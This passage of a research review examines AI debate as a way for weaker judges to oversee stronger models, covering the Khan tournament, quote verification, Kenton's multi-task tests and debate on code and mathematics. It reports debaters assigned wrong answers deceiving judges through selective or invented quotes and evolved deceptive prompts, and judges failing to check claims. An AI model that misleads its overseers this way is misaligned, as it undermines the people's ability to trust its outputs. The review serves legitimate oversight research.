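The researchers then had people judge two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, each arguing against a copy of itself. Accuracy was lower than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, which fits the trend, but it was similar for both debaters despite the gap in their ratings from model judges. The results with human judges therefore show a single increase in accuracy from two older models to GPT-4, measured on different questions, and not a steady rise.

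The GPT-4 results also differ from those of Michael and colleagues, whose human judges did no better with GPT-4 debates than with GPT-4 consultancies. In Khan and colleagues' first human experiment, judges did better with debate than with consultancy even without best-of-N or critiques, so the extra persuasiveness from those methods can't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Better prompts may explain some of it, as Michael and colleagues had suggested.

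### Different model judges

To see how much the results depended on the judge, Khan and colleagues also gave the tournament's transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Accuracy rose with debater skill for all three judges, but GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every skill level. It also separated good debaters from bad ones most sharply. When GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 debated GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8, the GPT-4-Turbo judge gave the stronger debater the win 82% of the time, compared with 75% for the Claude 2.1 judge and 70% for the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge. However, all three judges belonged to the same generation of models and probably shared some weaknesses.

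Taking the majority of three verdicts from a GPT-4-Turbo judge raised accuracy in debates by four percentage points, and showing the judge a few past debates with their correct verdicts raised it by up to six. In consultancies, majority voting lowered accuracy slightly. Majority voting reduces random mistakes, but it can't help when a one-sided argument misleads the judge the same way each time.

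The model judges were also overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers were swapped and was more than 98% confident both times.

### Extra rounds, mistakes and concessions

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16 sampling, and model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. After the second round, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell sharply, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high without improving. If debate works because each side can expose the other's falsehoods, more rounds should have helped.

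The single-round result is more surprising. Both sides write their first arguments at the same time, so a one-round debate contains no rebuttals. If the judge does just as well with two opening statements, the main benefit may come from seeing evidence for both answers. The 2018 proposal relied on refutation, but this experiment gives little evidence that refutation helped the judge.

Khan and colleagues suggested that the incorrect side became more persuasive to model judges in later rounds. This is hard to reconcile with their ratings of the draft arguments, since the GPT-4-Turbo preference model rated the incorrect side's drafts lower and the correct side's drafts higher as the rounds went on. More rounds did help judges in consultancies, perhaps because further questions made them less willing to believe the consultant.

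The researchers also read all 161 transcripts from the main test in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. These made up 12% of the debates and 22% of the consultancies. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater defending the right answer had used its evidence badly, usually by missing a quote that would have settled the question or by repeating an old one. In 26%, that debater had failed to answer its opponent properly, and in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. These percentages overlap because a wrong verdict could have more than one cause.

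Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. This is hopeful for the claim that better debaters help the truth, because a more careful debater could have found the missing quotes. It applies less well when the reader has to infer the answer, because better quotes would not be enough.

Debaters tended to concede when they were wrong, which complicates the accuracy figures. Small changes in wording could affect how often they conceded. For example, rewording part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Critique-and-refinement made the problem worse, because a critic with access to the story sometimes made demands that a debater with the wrong answer could not meet. The researchers reduced concessions by reminding debaters which answer they were defending and telling the critic to help them defend it.

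However, concessions probably did not create the trend. They lower a debater's overall rating, so frequent concessions would tend to give low-rated debaters a large advantage, the reverse of what the tournament found.

### Does the title claim too much?

When the researchers announced *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* on an online forum, one reader objected that the title presented the result of one set of experiments as a general law. The reader suggested changing "Leads" to "Led", since people working on AI policy might read only the title and conclude that persuasive AI is good for the truth.

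Another reader thought the title acceptable, since titles have little room for qualifications, but found the abstract misleading because it reported that debate consistently helped people and models answer questions without mentioning that the debaters had read a text the judge had not. One of the researchers accepted the criticism, promised to add qualifications and agreed that the reading task was narrow. The published version has the same title, but that sentence of the abstract begins "On the QuALITY comprehension task".

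The paper's appendix contains evidence for the objection. Before choosing the reading task, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten sets of questions, with no text hidden from the judge. On every set except TruthfulQA, debate was less accurate than the best of several ways of asking the model directly. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 could not follow the arguments well enough.

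Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later made the same criticism in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They write that most positive findings for debate come from experiments in which the judge cannot see the reference material. They argue that withholding information is a poor way to simulate a difference in ability, because a judge may be unable to spot a sophisticated lie even with all the relevant material. On three sets of expert-level questions, their judges were right in 49.2% of standard debates and 62.1% of exchanges in which the two models could change their minds and work towards agreement.

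In the forum discussion, one of the paper's researchers also said that debaters who knew their judge was a language model might find strange strategies to exploit it. The researcher would not have been surprised if these strategies broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The researchers did little to search for such strategies in the tournament, because they did not train the debaters to win.

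### Replications and later models

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the researchers' published code on 40 questions for about $60. GPT-4 Turbo filled every role and wrote a single draft of each argument. The judge answered 40% of questions correctly on its own, 82.5% after a debate and 85% after reading the story. It answered 75% correctly after debates in which it could question the debaters.

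The consultancy results also fit the ceiling described above. The judge believed the consultant on 39 of 40 questions when it argued for the right answer and on 27 of 40 when it argued for the wrong one. The consultant won 82.5% of the time overall, which capped the judge's accuracy at 67.5%. The judge's accuracy averages 65% across the two conditions, although Fleming's table gives a combined figure of 57.5%.

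This small replication confirms that the code works and that debate greatly helps a judge who cannot see the story. It tested only one level of debater skill, so it cannot confirm that skill helps. The judge was more accurate with its single-draft debaters (82.5%) than with the original's best-of-16 debaters (76%), but with 40 questions the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

No full rerun of the tournament with models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, with no hidden text, and did not vary their skill.

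*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor. It used the same reading task and a Swiss-style tournament, but the researchers improved the debaters' instructions instead of sampling many arguments. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. After each round, they discarded the lower-rated half and a language model wrote new versions of the remaining prompts. They repeated this for 20 generations with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

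With the smallest model, a prompt's persuasiveness rating had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This accuracy came from debates between identical copies, so the result is comparable to Khan and colleagues' self-play finding. The judge was at least as accurate on new questions when prompts were selected for winning as when they were selected for helping the judge find the right answer.

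The correlation comes from an experiment with only ten questions, where a single verdict can change a prompt's accuracy by ten percentage points. The researchers also made one of the seven styles deliberately inept, and kept its worst prompts and discarded its best. Including such poor debaters makes a strong correlation easier to obtain, but shows little about whether good debaters become more truthful as they improve. In a run with 100 questions, rational prompts improved fastest at first, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations.

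## How much does the truthful side owe to quotes the judge can check?

Every debater in the 2023 tournament could quote the story, and software showed the judge which quotes were real. Khan and colleagues say their results hold only for debates in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. The correct side's growing advantage could therefore come from better debating, the quotes, or both.

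### How the quote tool works

Debaters are told to put a marker around anything they quote. A program then searches the story for the same sequence of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quote verified if it finds a match and unverified otherwise. The program doesn't check words in ordinary quotation marks, and the judge is told to treat these as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

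The program marks a quote as verified only if its words match the story's exactly, so a debater who writes "vessel" where the story has "ship" loses the label even if the meaning is the same. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could turn a character's question into a statement and still get a verified quote. The program also doesn't check who is speaking, what the next sentence says or whether the passage supports the argument.

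Both sides see the labels from the next round on, and their instructions tell them to point out when the other side offers no direct quotes.

With Khan and colleagues' early prompts, GPT-4-Turbo accepted unverified quotes as readily as verified ones, despite the instruction to trust only verified quotes. To measure this, the researchers took finished debates on 150 questions, relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified or removed the labels, and had the judge decide again. Under the early prompts, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side's labels they changed. Under a stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the incorrect side's quotes were labelled unverified and low when the correct side's were. Khan and colleagues still list a tendency to accept unverified quotes among their model judges' biases.

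The same test shows how heavily a well-instructed judge relies on the labels. Relabelling the quotes changed the verdicts even though the words of the quotes stayed the same. Human judges may rely on quotes just as much. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through the experiments, 81% said they mostly used quotes to decide.

### Why an invented story can win

The story of Captain Venn from the first section shows what happens without the tool. Suppose the incorrect side describes a scene in which the engineer measures the fuel by hand, finds almost none and begs Venn to turn back. The correct side points out that the scene isn't in the story and describes the captain's log, in which Venn gives the recording as her reason. The incorrect side replies that the log entry is invented. The judge has two coherent accounts and can only go by which sounds more plausible.

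With the tool, the correct side can quote the log, but the incorrect side has nothing to quote for its scene. The missing quote is evidence against that side, because a debater with such a passage would probably have used it. Khan and colleagues give this as the reason their results may not extend to debates without verified evidence.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) gives some idea of how arguments fare on their own. One copy of a model gave the true answer to a TruthfulQA question, another defended a false one, and a third judged after a single turn. The five open models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and arguments ran from 30 to 300 words. Even the smaller models could talk the judge out of the true answer, often leaving it highly confident in the false one. Because the models were small and neither side could reply to the other, the result is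 weak evidence about longer debates between strong models.

### How a real quote can mislead

Verification stops debaters from inventing passages but not from quoting selectively. Suppose a captain writes in the log, "I told the crew we lacked the fuel, because the truth would have frightened them." The incorrect side quotes "we lacked the fuel", and the program marks it as verified. The judge will be misled unless the correct side notices the cut and quotes the whole sentence.

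In a consultancy, no opponent is there to quote the evidence a consultant leaves out. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts in Khan and colleagues' main human test, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to fit their answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

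An opponent helps only if it finds the missing passage, and debate verdicts were most often mistaken because the correct side used evidence poorly. In 14% of the mistaken verdicts, the story only implied the right answer, so readers had to make a large inference that no single quote could settle.

### Debates with only quotes or only arguments

To measure what the quotes contribute, Khan and colleagues compared formats in which the models could give only quotes, only arguments, or both, as in the standard format. The debater or consultant was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, and the judge was plain GPT-4-Turbo.

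In debate and in consultancy, judges were most accurate when they saw only quotes, less accurate when they saw quotes and arguments together, and least accurate when they saw only arguments. Khan and colleagues describe accuracy with quotes alone as much higher than with both. They suggest that the incorrect side can lie more easily without quotes, and that any free text makes that side more persuasive. They kept the standard format of arguments with quotes because it is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

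So in these debates, adding arguments to the quotes made the judge less accurate on balance. This agrees with the first human experiment in 2022, in which workers did best with snippets and no arguments. This finding and the good results after a single round both fit poorly with the original case for debate, which relies on refutation.

The strict filter on questions may have made quotes look especially useful, because the incorrect side has less to quote when the story clearly settles the question. If the evidence were spread over many passages, a judge might need an argument to see how the passages fit together.

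### Better debaters quote better

Khan and colleagues also counted the quotes some of the tournament's debaters used when debating copies of themselves. Within each family of models, versions with best-of-N or critique-and-refinement used more verified quotes on average than the plain version. Stronger debaters also tended to use longer verified quotes, while weaker ones repeated and made up quotes more often. The researchers counted a quote as fake if it was longer than seven words and shared no sequence of words with the story.

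Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotes were verified, and Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason it outranked Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The number of quotes alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the Claude models used the most quotes, though theirs were shorter.

Best-of-N sampling helps explain the pattern. The program labels the quotes in each draft before the preference model chooses the most persuasive draft, so drafts with verified quotes have a better chance of being chosen. Critics also had instructions to make sure that quotes matched the story exactly. The Elo ratings on this task therefore partly measure skill at finding useful passages and copying them accurately.

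Any part of the trend that comes from fewer botched quotes must level off once debaters copy every quote correctly. Debaters have more room to improve at finding the decisive passage, as the human judges' mistakes show. That improvement also seems likely to favour the correct side, because a better search of the story will usually turn up more support for the right answer than for the wrong one.

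The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Stronger models also reason and write better, and Khan and colleagues did not vary quoting skill alone.

### The missing experiment

The ablation is easy to over-read. It shows that quotes raise accuracy when the debaters are strong. The tournament shows that accuracy rises with skill when quotes are available. Neither shows what happens to the correct side's advantage as debaters improve without quotes:

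| | Weak debaters | Strong debaters |
|---|---|---|
| With verified quotes | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
| Without quotes | Not measured | Lower than with quotes |

The missing result for weak debaters without quotes matters because different values would support opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong debaters bring the judge to 75% accuracy with quotes and 60% without them. If weak debaters without quotes bring the judge to 52%, skill still helps the truthful side without quotes, but less than it does with them. If they bring the judge to 65%, skill without quotes helps the incorrect side more. The ablation is consistent with both cases.

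Extra sampling helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, even though they had the quote tool. A skilled debater that could freely invent passages might gain even more when assigned the wrong answer. But a debate always has an opponent who can object, and a strong opponent may be good at exposing inconsistencies in an invented story. The existing data cannot settle which effect would be larger.

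No published experiment appears to have varied both the debaters' skill and whether they could use quotes. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Each of the tournament's 20 debaters could argue against a copy of itself on the same 400 questions, without quotes. This would take 8,000 debates, about a third as many as the tournament itself.

The closest existing evidence comes from the school mathematics experiment by Sudhir and colleagues, whose debaters had no text to quote. There too, the truthful side's advantage grew with skill. Across the four debate formats, each extra point of average score went with 0.67 to 1.96 extra points of advantage. But the trend was tentative, and the judge could see the whole problem and check the reasoning, so a debater could not win by inventing facts. The result shows that the trend can appear without a quote tool, but not whether it would hold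 if the judge could check nothing.

### Other evidence a judge can check

The same experiment gave a calculator to some debaters but not to the judge, so the tool widened the gap between them instead of helping the judge verify anything. Sudhir and colleagues suggest adding code execution, web search and formal verification, in which software checks a proof step by step, in later experiments.

Kenton and colleagues used a quote checker on three sets of questions: the science-fiction stories, a set with short articles, and a set of very hard science questions with articles that explain the answers. Debaters and judges could both use it to confirm that a passage came from the article. Judges who saw a debate did better than those who answered without the article, but no better than those who read it. Kenton and colleagues call it artificial to limit the judge to short verified quotes. Reading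 the source is better for a judge who has time, so quotes help most when the source is too long or too technical for the judge.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the gain from debate in earlier experiments came from retrieving evidence and not from better checking, because the gain shrank when the judge could see the passage. In their own tests on programming and logic puzzles, a critic could point to something the judge could work through, such as an input on which a program fails. This helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, judges checked much less once a critic's speech was in the transcript and tended to summarise its objections instead. Khan and colleagues had also found, with their early prompts, that checkable evidence is of little use when the judge doesn't check it.

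Outside fiction, debaters can cite published sources. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave GPT-4o reference material and had it argue over 121 factual claims about COVID-19. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. They answered true or false before and after taking part in a three-round debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancies. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the latter was not statistically significant.

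The consultancies also show how persuasive a one-sided case with citations can be. In 140 sessions, a judge began with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, and only 49.3% of those judges still had the right answer at the end. Rahman and colleagues tested a single debater model and had no condition without sources, so their study does not measure how much the citations helped or whether the benefit grows with the debater's skill.

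Another problem with real sources, such as scientific papers, is that they can be wrong, so a debater can quote one accurately in support of a false claim. Stories don't have this problem. A story can't be wrong about its own plot, so a complete and relevant quote settles the matter.

Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on verifiable evidence suited to the subject, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They leave open whether their approach would work when a question depends on a large body of literature rather than one story of about 8,000 tokens. They also note that a stronger model may know things from its training that are hard to cite and hard to confirm with any particular tool. The judge would have to take a debater's word for such knowledge, as in a debate without quotes.

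## Does the advantage hold in mathematics, code and other subjects?

When the judge can't see the story being debated, a debater can win by quoting the right line. In mathematics, programming or logic, the judge usually sees the whole problem, so the debaters can offer only their reasoning. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in both situations, using nine sets of questions and about five million calls to language models.

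### Nine sets of questions and four judges

The nine sets fall into three types. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each set.

| Type | Sets of questions | What the debaters have that the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA, graduate-level science, with an expert's explanation of the answer | The text |
| Nothing hidden | GSM8K school mathematics; PrOntoQA logic puzzles; TruthfulQA; MMLU exam questions; GPQA without the explanation | Greater ability, if the judge is a weaker model |
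| Images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures | Nothing, because the judge and debaters were the same model |

Each question offered two answers, but the source of the wrong answer varied between question sets. For most multiple-choice sets, the experimenters picked a wrong option at random. For school mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short programs per problem, and the experimenters paired one that gave the right number with one that did not. For the logic puzzles, they took a correct chain of reasoning and swapped "is" and "is not". So how hard the wrong answer was to defend depended on the subject as well as on what the judge could see.

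In the main tests, both debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer ones. They argued for three rounds, choosing the most persuasive of four drafts each time. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model and the weakest of the four), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. The comparison with a judge answering alone, without the hidden text, was less favourable:

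| Judge | Debate on hidden-text questions | Debate with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the picture questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the best stand-ins for a weaker supervisor, and they show a small benefit or none. The GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence by itself, because it is one of four comparisons and would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

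Kenton and colleagues suggest that these models were at a disadvantage as judges because judging a debate is less familiar to them than answering questions. Developers train models to answer questions directly and choose training methods partly by the models' scores on question-answering tests. Some training on judging might therefore produce a larger gain. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding did not help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

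The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the correct side had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In six of the 12 about TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous and the incorrect side had exploited the ambiguity. In the reading task, the judge was mostly wrong because the correct side had failed to use its evidence, but in the logic puzzles the correct side had usually argued well enough, so a better debater could not have helped much.

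### Ratings outside the reading task

To test whether stronger debaters gain more when arguing for the right answer, Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing from four drafts. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing its opponent's. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings sampled evenly across the question sets, and the researchers rated each debater separately for arguing right and wrong answers.

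All five debaters had higher ratings when defending right answers, particularly on questions with no hidden text. But this advantage grew with skill only on hidden-text questions, and only slightly.

Judge accuracy followed the same pattern. It rose with debater strength on hidden-text questions, where stronger debaters had clearly higher ratings, but changed little when nothing was hidden and the ratings were closer together. Kenton and colleagues chart the gain without giving a slope, and describe the effect across tasks as "relatively small". They conclude that Khan and colleagues' finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY.

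The flat trend is hard to interpret because the judge was at least as capable as every debater. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judges Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5 on a school mathematics problem, it can often work out the answer itself. It will then favour the correct side regardless of the debaters' skill, which would produce the steady advantage seen here. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge and got somewhat similar results, apart from higher ratings for Gemma 7B, but only the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro were clearly stronger than that judge.

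The sample was also much smaller than in Khan and colleagues' tournament, so the study could have missed a modest trend. Because each debater made only an opening statement, the ratings do not measure skill at refuting an opponent, which should matter most when the judge can see the whole problem and needs help finding the mistake.

### When a debater chooses its answer

In all the ratings above, the experimenters assigned each debater its answer. A model in ordinary use argues for the answer it believes, so a supervisor needs to catch the errors in those answers. Kenton and colleagues studied this case with a format they called open debate. The protagonist defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and its opponent defends the other answer. In open consultancy, the matching baseline, the model argues for its preferred answer with no opponent.

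The analysis used only existing debates in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of questions with nothing hidden and 71% of picture questions.

Judges were somewhat more accurate with open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much more accurate with open debate when it had chosen wrongly. With a lone consultant, they tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

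Average accuracy can hide this difference. In an invented example, a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always believes a lone consultant is right 84 times but catches none of the 16 errors, so training on that judge's verdicts would reinforce every mistake. A judge who watches debates and accepts 90% of the model's right answers and half of its wrong ones is also right about 84 times, but catches eight errors.

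On hidden-text questions, open consultancy led to higher accuracy overall, because the model was usually right and judges usually believed it. The size of debate's lead when the model chose a wrong answer is uncertain, because the questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average. Consultants misled judges more often when they had chosen a wrong answer than when they had been assigned one, and Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions were harder.

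### Two results on school mathematics

There is evidence both for and against a growing advantage in school mathematics. The evidence against comes from an exploratory 2024 experiment in the project that later led to the benchmark by Sudhir and colleagues. The researchers took 100 GSM8K problems and generated a wrong answer to each, with a supporting proof. Seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and three small Llama models, debated one another in a single turn, and four models judged. The researchers then rated the debaters by Kenton and colleagues' method.

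Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate on problems the judges could read in full, although Khan and colleagues had found that they did when the stories were hidden from the judges.

However, the persuasiveness ratings in this experiment were a poor guide to reasoning ability. GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the group, came last with both Llama judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first with both GPT judges, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Judges seemed to favour debaters from their own family of models, as Kenton and colleagues had suspected. If ratings mostly reflect a judge's taste in writing, there is little reason to expect them to predict accuracy. The result shows that more persuasive debaters didn't necessarily help these judges, but it doesn't show what happens when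 debaters improve at mathematics.

The evidence in favour comes from Sudhir and colleagues (2025), who reported a growing advantage, also on GSM8K problems. Their debaters were generally stronger, and they tried to make the wrong answers hard to spot by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic slips.

Part of that growth may come from the way Sudhir and colleagues measured skill. They averaged a model's scores for defending the right and wrong answers, giving more weight to the higher score, rather than counting wins against other debaters. When a model debates a copy of itself, both scores depend only on the probability the judge assigns to the right answer. If that probability is 0.7, their formulas give a skill of about −0.43 and an advantage of 0.8. If it is 0.9, skill rises to about −0.29 and the advantage to 1.6. So when a judge is usually right, anything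 that makes its verdicts more decisive raises both skill and advantage. A test that rated debaters in matches against one another would avoid this.

### Early attempts with code

Code seems well suited to debate because a program either works or it doesn't, and a debater can point to the line that fails. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results on programming tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. GPT-5-mini debated with the smaller GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The debaters had no assigned sides. In some formats, two models each proposed a solution, and the judge could rule both right or both wrong.

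Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. On programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% after two separate consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was correct 62% of the time after consultancies and 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge concluded that one debater must be right because both were confident and answered each other's objections.

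Improving the debaters helped on ARC-AGI puzzles, the harder task. When one GPT-5-mini proposed a solution and another criticised it, choosing the best of four drafts of each speech raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1%. In consultancies, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. In two comparisons on the programming tasks, consultancy gained about two points more than debate from the extra drafts. The effect of skill therefore depended on the task, even with the same models and format.

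Some of the failure on code came from flaws in the benchmark rather than from debate. Elasky and colleagues later reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original programming benchmark and found at least one problem in 646 of them, usually an ambiguous specification or a faulty test. On such tasks, a critic could win by truthfully predicting that a correct program would fail a broken test. They attributed the earlier surge in wrong verdicts to these flaws, although those experiments had already used a partly repaired version of the benchmark. Faulty tests can't explain the poor results on ARC-AGI, where an answer is right only if it matches the target grid exactly.

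### A critic that may agree

For their main experiment, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with more reliable answers: 976 competition programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In their proposer-critic debates, one copy of the stronger model proposes a solution, a second copy decides whether it agrees, and both defend their positions for two rounds. The weaker judge sees the problem and everything the debaters write, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

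Because the proposer is usually right, accuracy would flatter a judge who always agrees. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge labels each solution "correct" or "incorrect". For each label, precision is the share of solutions given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two labels' F1 scores. If 60% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts every solution, accuracy is 60%, but F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only about 0.38.

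The experiment covered five pairings of debater and judge. The table below gives the share of problems that each model solved alone, the gain from debate over consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a right verdict:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 points | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
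| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable. They therefore report gains of 7 to 16 points on three pairings. These came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions; the share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more useful improvement for training, because a judge who accepts a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

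The gains also appear in plain accuracy, so they do not depend on macro-F1, which tends to favour a judge whose verdicts are more balanced. Accuracy rose by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in the three successful pairings, and by about one point in the other two, which was not significant. The extra text alone does not explain the gains. On the code problems, adding a second proposer with its own solution and defence did not significantly help the judge in the first pairing, and it made the judge in the last pairing worse.

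### The critic-judge gap

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why only some pairings showed a gain. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They measured this critic-judge gap by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the proposed solution. In the two pairings without a gain, the gap was close to zero, so the judge had little to learn from the critic.

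All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them. They solved 60% to 74% of problems alone but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. This included the debaters in pairings without a gain, so being better at checking than solving does not by itself explain the gains.

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. If the critic says a program fails on an empty list, the judge has to work through the program with an empty list. A judge that doesn't do this may just report that the critic raised a concern about empty lists and then choose a side. The checking rates in the table show the difference, most clearly for the gpt-oss judge.

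The evidence for the second condition is weaker. The checking rates cover only the judge's correct verdicts, and the rates for code come from about 20 sampled transcripts per verdict type. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's. This could mean that the judge checked the critic's claims and found them sound, or that it mostly adopted the critic's view. In the same study, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics make their mistakes on harder problems, but it also suggests that the judge often accepted the critic's mistakes.

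Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge in the first pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and had it judge the existing transcripts. The stronger judge was much better at evaluating consultancies and no worse at evaluating debates, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When the judge also used the simpler prompt, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant.

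Five pairings are a small sample, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show whether either condition matters alone. Both puzzle pairings used leading commercial models and succeeded, while all three code pairings used open models and two failed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from that of the models. In every pairing, the critic and judge belonged to the same model family, so they may have missed the same errors.

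The experiment also cannot show whether the truthful side's advantage grows with skill. No one had to defend a known wrong answer, so that advantage cannot be calculated, and the researchers did not vary the debaters' skill while keeping the judge fixed. Because the critic was allowed to agree, the setup was closer to a second opinion than to the contest that Irving and colleagues proposed. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

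### Why mathematics is harder to score

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because a final answer can be right for the wrong reasons. In one trial debate, the critic approved a solution with the correct final number without checking the step the whole argument depended on. A benchmark that grades only the final number would count that debate as a success. In another, about sharing candy among 25 students, the critic endorsed a neat derivation whose answer was wrong. In the mathematics experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model could also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

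In June 2026, the researchers added competition mathematics, using the same three pairings they had used for code. Debate scored higher than consultancy in all three. For the strongest pairing, macro-F1 was 0.69 after a debate and 0.54 after a consultancy. The gpt-oss score improved from 0.68 to 0.75, though it had not improved on code.

Debate looks less useful when compared with a judge who saw only the solution and no arguments. That judge scored 0.64 in the strongest pairing, 0.75 with gpt-oss and 0.63 in the weakest, where debate reached only 0.58. In two of the three pairings, debate did no better than this judge, and it beat consultancy there because a one-sided defence made the judge worse.

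### Which differences between tasks fit the results?

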